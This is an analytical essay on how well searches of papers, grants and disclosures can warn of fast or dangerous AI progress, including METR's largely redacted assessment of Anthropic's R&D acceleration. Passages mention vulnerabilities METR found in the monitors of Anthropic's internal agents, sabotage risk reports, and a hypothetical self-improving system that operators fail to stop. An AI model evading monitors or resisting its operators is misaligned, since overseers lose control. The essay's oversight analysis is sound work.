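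The result was 221 signals in twelve clusters, from aerospace and energy to quantum computing. The AI cluster has 25, including machine unlearning (removing the effect of some training data from a model), trustworthy AI and several kinds of federated learning, which trains a model without collecting the data in one place.

The list also includes large language models, with an activeness of 99%. Interoperable Europe's *JRC Report highlights Europe’s position in scientific research* (2025) announced the list in April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Messenger RNA vaccines are on the list too, long after the pandemic made them famous. Activeness becomes high only after a surge in papers, so a high score can easily come too late to serve as a warning. The phrases also came from records up to 2021, so the software could not have proposed a term coined in 2022 or later.

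### Did the earlier signals come true?

The JRC published three earlier lists, all by Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (2019) had 256 signals. A second report with the same title (2021) had 75 signals and four broader groups, and *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021* (2022) had 93 signals.

The lists contain both successes and failures. The second, which the JRC drew up in early 2021, included text-to-image synthesis more than a year before image generators such as Stable Diffusion became popular. The third came from a search in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, using data that ended in 2020, and has no entry for language models. In the second exercise, the software also found 106 bursts connected with COVID-19. One was "george floyd", the man whose murder by a police officer in 2020 led to worldwide protests. The JRC set these bursts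 aside, but they show that a burst of papers need not be about a technology.

A proper check would score every signal, but nobody seems to have published one. Eulaerts and colleagues promised in 2019 to ask experts about the signals' future impact and to validate the method in scientific journals. The follow-up, *Technologies at a very early stage of development* (Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues, 2020), instead examined Europe's position and found it vulnerable in 179 of the 256 technologies. The JRC's reports cite two comparisons with expert reviews of renewable energy, but agreement with experts doesn't show that the signals were right. In September 2026, Gracia looked for commercial providers or public programmes that publish verdicts on their own past lists and found none.

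A list of 93 phrases chosen from millions is useful only if those phrases are more likely than others to matter later. The JRC could reply that it never claimed to predict anything. It warns in its lists that some signals may lead nowhere, and EU Policy Lab's *Technology Foresight watch at PolyFutures* (2026) calls foresight "often misunderstood as attempting to predict what is coming". That is a fair defence of scenarios, which explore several possible futures, but a weaker defence of such a list.

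Eulaerts and colleagues printed the query for each of the 93 signals, so anyone with access to Scopus could check whether the signals grew by counting the papers published since. They would also need a control group of phrases that had similar counts and activeness but did not make the list, to tell how many of the 93 would have grown anyway.

### An early signature for AI topics

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* does include such a check. It takes keywords from 80,814 papers at the five conferences. A topic has the study's early pattern if it meets four conditions:

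- It first reached three papers a year within the last three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It now has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The study sets the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applies them to 223 topics as they stood in 2022. A topic counts as exploding if it at least tripled at its peak in 2023–2025.

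| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Had the pattern | 19 | 52 |
| Did not have it | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 topics with the pattern, 19 exploded (27% precision). That is twice the 13.5% rate among all topics, but it means nearly three out of four alerts were false. Of the 30 topics that exploded, 19 had the pattern (63% recall). One that didn't was "interpretability", research into how models work inside, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to meet the first condition.

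This is a respectable result for four simple conditions, but two features of the test make it less impressive. The first is that the threshold for an explosion depends on the field's overall growth, despite the study's claim that it doesn't. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that tripled over those years raised its share by only about a third. Federated learning, one of the false alarms, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, which roughly kept pace with the field.

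The test was also less independent than it looks. The four conditions were inspired by five well-known cases, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of building three-dimensional scenes that became popular in 2024. The thresholds may have come only from the earlier data, but whoever chose the conditions already knew what had happened in the test years.

In the 2025 data, 126 topics had the pattern. If the pattern predicts growth as well as it did in the test, about 34 of them will triple. The study singles out five to watch from 2026 to 2028.

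| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and extra computing at the time of use | 47 | 216 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents before answering) | 22 | 97 |
| Language models that handle images or sound as well as text | 12 | 67 |
| AI agents | 12 | 51 |
| World models (predicting how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 |

Anyone can check these forecasts when the conference papers appear. But companies were already selling AI agents and reasoning models when the study came out in June 2026, so even if all five forecasts come true, most will be forecasts of further growth in something already well known.

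### Predictions sealed in advance

Gracia proposes a stricter way to test early detection. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster fixes the date of the prediction, the full set of candidate topics, a list of twenty chosen from them, and the rule for judging it. For a list dated 30 June of year Y, the rule compares the number of papers in the year before with the number three years after:

Champion: n(Y+3) ≥ 3 × n(Y−1), and n(Y+3) ≥ 100

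Failure: n(Y+3) ≤ 0.7 × n(Y−1)

A topic with 40 papers in 2019 and 130 in 2023 would count as a champion for a list dated June 2020. Only about one in 70 PubMed topics becomes a champion, while about one in 11 becomes a failure. Counting failures matters because a method could otherwise score well by listing every briefly popular topic.

Gracia applied the rule to several methods, each of which chose twenty topics a year from 2017 to 2022, or 120 in all.

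| How the topics were chosen | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Gracia's detector | 85 | 3 |

The second row from the bottom is the most instructive. The detector first narrows all topics to a set of candidates, and a random draw from that set already finds 15 times as many champions as a draw from all topics. Comparing the detector with a draw from all topics would count that narrowing twice, so Gracia compares it with a random draw from the candidates. The detector finds 3.2 times as many champions as that draw, and the ratio stays between 2.5 and 5.0 under nine other versions of the rule.

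Rising counts alone can be a misleading signal. Choosing the fastest-growing topics found 22 champions, but more than twice as many of the chosen topics later shrank by at least 30%. Burst detection did much better, with about as many failures as expected by chance.

The detector's own score is weaker evidence than it looks. Gracia developed the detector over months, already knowing these outcomes, and has not published how it works or which candidates it considers. The counting conventions are also secret, so readers can't recount the verdicts exactly. Gracia declares a financial interest in Loxyn, the company that owns the detector and sells its lists. Gracia is unusually open about these problems in the paper and makes no claim about future performance based on the past results.

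That claim will depend on six sealed lists of twenty topics each. To seal a list, Gracia calculated a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and recorded it in the Bitcoin blockchain through a timestamping service. Nobody can read the list from the fingerprint, but once Gracia releases the file, anyone can check that it is the original. Five lists are due to be judged in early 2029 and one in early 2030. Only the last two lists Gracia sealed use exactly the version of the detector that scored 85. If the detector keeps up that rate, about 14 of the twenty topics on each of those two lists will be champions, compared with four or five by chance.

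### Eight research funders

Gracia also used the rule to compare the detector with eight research funders. For each funder, the comparison used the candidate topics named in the most grants each year, up to twenty. The last column shows how many of the detector's 63 distinct champions the funder had named in a grant before the detector listed them.

| Funder | Champions | Failures | Named before the detector |
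|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome (UK charity) | 28.8% | 15.3% | 23 |
| National Institutes of Health (US) | 20.8% | 14.2% | 56 |
| UK Research and Innovation | 35.8% | 14.2% | 48 |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 10.0% | 46 |
| National Research Agency (France) | 27.4% | 20.4% | 32 |
| National Science Foundation (US) | 25.8% | 16.7% | 42 |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 18.9% | 8 |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 21.7% | 4 |
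| Gracia's detector | 70.8% | 2.5% | – |

This does not mean the detector would be better at giving out research money. Funders are not trying to pick the topics that will generate the most papers, and the software missed any grant that described a topic in different words. Gracia calls the comparison exploratory and does not draw that conclusion.

The last column, which is more interesting for early warning, shows that when a funder named a champion first, it typically did so two to five years before the detector. But funders name so many topics that a grant for a topic is, by itself, weak evidence that it will become a champion. Among the candidates that the National Institutes of Health had funded, 20.8% became champions, almost exactly the rate for all candidates. Grant records could therefore give an analyst years of warning about a topic they already have a reason to watch, but they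 would be a poor way to find such topics.

### Why past successes are weak evidence

Signs picked out in hindsight, such as those CSET found for Wuhan, prove little. Gracia's paper opens with another example. The detector, when applied to old records, dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved it. Gracia then says the case "demonstrates nothing", because it was chosen for being famous.

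Testing on many past cases, called backtesting, is better, but a forecaster can still try many methods and report the best. Gracia tried hundreds. To measure how high a score luck alone could produce, Gracia then shuffled the verdicts at random 20,000 times and kept the best method each time. The highest score was 47 champions, compared with an average of 26.7 for a single random draw. A score of 85 is therefore too high to be explained by luck, but a score of 45 from the best of hundreds of methods could have been luck.

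Information from the future can also get into a backtest. One revision of the detector scored well, but Gracia then noticed that it had used data up to 2025 to judge topics from 2021. Its prediction of the collapse in COVID-19 papers had therefore drawn on data that already showed the collapse. Without the later data, its score fell sharply. Gracia had already sealed a list made with the faulty version and had to leave it unchanged.

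A prediction fixed in advance rules out both problems if somebody eventually scores it, which doesn't always happen. Gracia describes a 2020 study that predicted exceptionally fast growth in ten research areas and included a promise to score the predictions once data for 2021 were available. Gracia found no sign that anybody had scored them.

Publishing a forecast openly, as the June 2026 study did, prevents later changes to it as effectively as sealing it. But researchers may read it and move into the topics it names, which would help it come true. The study even offers its conditions as a guide to choosing a research direction. Sealing the list avoids this, but then nobody is warned until it is opened. An analyst could give the list privately to the people who need the warning and publish only its fingerprint.

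### Growth, capability and danger

A warning about AI usually contains three claims: that a topic will grow, that a capability will arrive, and that harm will follow. An analyst should write each as a separate prediction. For self-improving AI, the predictions might look like this.

| Claim | A prediction that somebody could score |
|---|---|
| The topic will grow | Its share of new AI papers on arXiv in 2028 will be at least three times its share in 2026 |
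| The capability will arrive | By the end of 2028, two independent groups will show a system improving its own improvement procedure, in a fair comparison on an equal budget |
| Harm will follow | By the end of 2030, such a system will cause serious damage after its operators have tried and failed to stop it |

The June 2026 study and Gracia's main results test only the first kind of claim, and no one has scored the JRC's lists even on that. A topic can grow because a method works, because it is proving harder than expected, or because a funder favors it.

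Gracia made one attempt to test something closer to the second claim, using 125 drug molecules, of which 109 survived development and 16 did not. Ranking the molecules by their early rise in papers placed a survivor above a failed molecule 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. With only 16 failures the estimate is rough, and drugs are not AI systems, but this is a direct example of growth in papers failing to predict whether their subject will succeed.

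Harm and the number of papers can even move in opposite directions. COVID-19 was one of the detector's three failures because researchers wrote far fewer papers about it once the worst of the pandemic had passed. The rule was correct about the number of papers, but the disease had killed millions of people.

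## When the important work is not published

The argument for searching public documents has four premises:

1. Dangerous advances in AI have precursors.
2. Somebody writes about the precursors in public.
3. The records appear early enough for people to act.
4. A searcher can recognise them.

Searches can give warning of an advance only if all four premises hold for it, so moderate doubts about each premise compound. If each premise holds for 80% of the dangerous advances that satisfy the ones before it, searches will give warning of about 41% of them (0.8⁴). A single very weak premise can lower that share further. If companies write publicly about the precursors of only one dangerous advance in ten, searches can give warning of at most 10%, however good the queries and screening are.

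### Sudden advances

Researchers may train a model by familiar methods and discover only afterwards that it can do something dangerous. Outsiders then have no chance of predicting the ability, because even the researchers did not expect it.

A jump that surprises outsiders may still have had precursors. Someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that the company made one big step with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. thezvi doubts this but considers it a valid reading. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to its human researchers and withheld the details because they were too sensitive. If that is right, the jump had an ordinary precursor, a research advance that people at the company knew about but did not publish.

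Large advances also need staff and computing power, which are harder to hide, but tracking these may not reveal when progress speeds up. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An analyst who watched only chip orders and new data centres could have missed the change.

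### What companies leave out

In 2020, OpenAI published details of the design, training and data of its language model GPT-3. Two years later, Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues contrast this openness with the minimal disclosure of 2026. Companies have no legal duty to reveal most of what an analyst would want to know, including what drives progress and how much of their research AI now does.

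Counting each company's papers could easily miss this change. A company might keep publishing fifty papers a year but replace the ones on training methods with papers on safety tests and uses of its products. It would be more informative to list specific facts, such as the model's design, its training data and the computing power used, and record which of them the company gives for each new model.

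Companies still publish a good deal, and some of it is new. In September 2026, Anthropic released three measures of its own work (summarised by Infobae) that nobody could have worked out from papers and patents. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. More than 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its internal platform, and its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of over a billion decisions, or more than 20,000. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety.

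OpenAI then released data in November that Mother Jones calls richer than METR's public evidence on Anthropic. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, which suggests that the leading companies were not all speeding up equally.

But the companies choose what to measure and how to describe it. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing a staff survey without giving the question or how long people spent on it. In later informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak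 evidence.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gives an unusually good idea of how much companies keep back. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, years of data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances.

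METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on this evidence but could not disclose the evidence itself.

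Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument because, if he is right, publishing the document that would best warn the public could also make the danger arrive sooner.

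Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and some of the remaining evidence is ambiguous. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Anthropic had withheld less from some earlier documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and redacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public did not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February document that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. That document's argument still relied substantially on internal tests and internal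 monitoring for signs of acceleration, so a document can evidently withhold its main evidence without any redactions.

Even a searcher who finds the right sentence in the right document can come away with too low an estimate because of how the company worded it. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a line from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement was defensible, because the private report's central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

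### How far behind is the public record?

When METR's study came out on 5 November, Anthropic had three unreleased internal models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022.

The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Without those models, Mythos could still be seen as a single jump. No search could have found the data on them, which were the most informative.

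A fixed delay also hides more as research speeds up. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay used to. Outside reviews can add further delay. METR published its comments on parts of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and on parts of the August report in October and November.

In defence of the searches, many precursors take years. A company needs planning permission long before it can switch on a data centre, and some research funders named growing topics two to five years before software detected them. The premise about timing is therefore much more plausible for buildings, chips and robots than for a new training method, which a company can use in its next model within months. For patents, the 18-month wait makes the problem worse.

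### Reading a silence

Missing papers can be evidence. The best-known case is that of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942, while stationed near Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, he went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded to his discovery. He found no response, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. The historian David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

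Flyorov was right, as physicists in the United States had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940. His letter came more than three years before the public learned of the bomb. But Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the subject in 1941, so the missing papers were not the Soviet government's only warning, and probably not its most important one.

His inference worked because fission had been one of the busiest topics in physics, and several groups at different universities had stopped publishing on it at the same time. A gap in one group's papers is much weaker evidence. If a group publishes four papers a year on average, at random times, the chance that it publishes nothing is about 14% in a given six months and about 2% in a given year. An analyst who watches 100 such groups should expect about 14 to publish nothing in any half-year by chance.

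Longer silences usually have ordinary causes too. In an invented example, an analyst follows 1,000 researchers who used to publish steadily. Ten join a secret project, and nine of those stop publishing. Of the other 990, 99 (10%) also stop, because they have changed jobs or topics, fallen ill or retired. Only nine of the 108 silent researchers (8%) are therefore in the secret project. Silence is fairly good evidence of secret work, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but the share is still low because secret projects are rare.

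If three groups in different places stop publishing at about the same time, the combined ratio could be as high as 9³, or 729, but only if the ordinary causes are independent. A database fault can make all three seem to stop at once, so the analyst should rule that out first.

| Possible reason for the silence | What else the analyst would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Chance | The group has had gaps of this length before |
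| New job | The author has a new employer, and former colleagues carry on with the topic |
| New topic | The author still publishes, but on something else |
| Database gap | Unrelated papers from the same journals have vanished too |
| Secrecy | Several groups stop together, their members stay in their posts, and the journals carry on with other subjects |

An AI researcher may stop publishing because of a new job. A professor who moves to a company that seldom publishes will publish less, whether the new work is dangerous or routine. CSET counts disappearing researchers among its signs of progress towards general AI, but an analyst who notices a disappearance should check where the person now works before drawing any conclusion.

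Flyorov's method is of little use for a company that has kept its training methods secret for years. Another month without a paper is expected, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Silence is more informative when it is new and specific. For example, a company might report results from the same safety test for five models in a row and omit them for the sixth. The company may simply have dropped a test that had become too easy, but an analyst can at least ask why the results are missing.

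### Closed databases and mistaken fears

An analyst can also mistake their own lack of access for secrecy. For example, after the main Chinese journal database disappeared from CSET's list of sources, many Chinese researchers could have seemed to stop publishing.

Even while CSET had access to the journals, it could not read the full text of Chinese theses and dissertations for its study of 850 papers on topics that might lead to general AI. Judging by their titles, more theses and dissertations than journal papers may have been on the subject. CSET also warns that countries seldom share strategic research, so publications may cover only part of a country's work.

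CSET argues that each country should hide less, because restricting access to journals can lead a rival to make false assumptions and then take measures against a threat that does not exist. Its example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, which was in fact ahead. CSET adds that a country unable to learn about its rival from open sources will probably turn to spying, which gives scientists on both sides more reason for secrecy.

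This argument is convincing about the risk that secrecy leads to exaggerated fears, but less so as a general case for openness, because a rival may also learn something from a paper that reassures it. CSET accepts that countries have a right to national defence, and recommends keeping enough research visible for each side to judge the other's work.

Analysts should treat secrecy as only one of several possible explanations for a lack of publications. If they count every published paper as evidence of a Chinese programme and every missing paper as evidence that the programme has gone secret, no result could lower their estimate.

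### Boasts, new names and decoys

So far the developers have only withheld information. They can also publish things that are misleading, and doing so is often cheap.

Boasting to win grants or investors is probably the most common distortion. One defence is to ask whose interests a statement serves, since statements that harm the speaker's interests are usually more credible.

A laboratory can hide work from a keyword search by renaming it. If its papers replace "self-improving agent" with "automated maintenance of training pipelines", the count for the old term will fall while the research continues. A citation search could still find the new papers. If the number of papers using the old term falls but the number citing the topic's main sources does not, the analyst should look for a new name.

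A decoy is false evidence of a project that does not exist. A government could announce an institute and advertise posts to make a rival waste money on a response. Say 90% of institutes with a serious programme advertise for certain specialists, and only 10% of institutes without one do. An advertisement then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a fifth of the institutes that have no serious programme and would not otherwise advertise now do so as decoys, the 10% rises to 28% and the ratio falls to 3.2. A large electricity supply or thousands of working chips are much more expensive to fake, so an analyst should give evidence of these more weight when somebody may be trying to deceive them.

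People may also change their behaviour because they know what an analyst is watching. CSET published its signs and its bilingual keyword list, and anyone working on general AI can read them. Keeping some indicators private would help, but then outsiders could not check how well they work. Analysts could also use records that people write for somebody else, such as a planning application or a supplier's accounts, because people can be penalised for false statements in them.

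A good relationship with a company can also influence an evaluator. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Analysts who use only public documents face less of this pressure because they don't need companies to give them access.

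Recognising a warning is difficult even without deception. METR had internal data and frequent meetings with Anthropic's specialists, but its view of what might slow the company down changed several times as it learned more. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion. Anyone working from abstracts and job advertisements should be much less confident.

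### What insiders can supply

Disclosure laws could give officials facts that no search would find. Fist and colleagues describe two bills in the US Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports about internal models found to be capable of greatly speeding up AI research.

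An incident report made within 72 hours comes far sooner than a paper or a patent. But a confidential report would warn only the officials who received it, and they would depend on the company to recognise an incident and describe it honestly. Fist and colleagues hope that companies will choose to share the science behind their progress, and do not want a law that forces them to publish it. However, competition gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

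Whistleblowers can reveal what a company chooses to leave out, including how a private report differs from its public version. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers. However, an employee may see only one part of the work, and a monitoring system can't rely on the right person speaking up. thezvi supports the more direct approach of having Congress subpoena METR's full report.

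Resident evaluators can look for problems that nobody has reported. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The finding helps readers interpret Anthropic's figure of one blocked decision in 47,000, which cannot include misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Anthropic has since offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

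That access still depends on company policy. During the November study, Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR could not confirm figures such as the 6% for safety.

Such access is also very uneven. From the start of 2025 to early November 2026, METR's list of updates includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's reports, models or monitoring, and three of OpenAI's. It has none devoted to Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, although METR has run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta. The list does not cover all of METR's work, but members of the public who relied on it would know more about the most cooperative companies than about the others.

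Searches can be more useful for everyone else. A US disclosure law would have little effect on a laboratory that operates only in China, and evaluators cannot visit a project they do not know about. But an analyst does not need permission to read a Chinese city's announcement of a general AI platform, a supplier's account of a large computing contract, or users' reports of what a released model has done. These records will rarely reveal a training method, but they can show that a project exists, who works on it and roughly how large it is.

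Each approach can also improve the other. If a search finds a company buying far more computing power than its known products seem to need, officials or evaluators can ask what the extra computing power is for. Evaluators can tell analysts which public signs changed when a company's research sped up, even if they cannot publish the underlying data.
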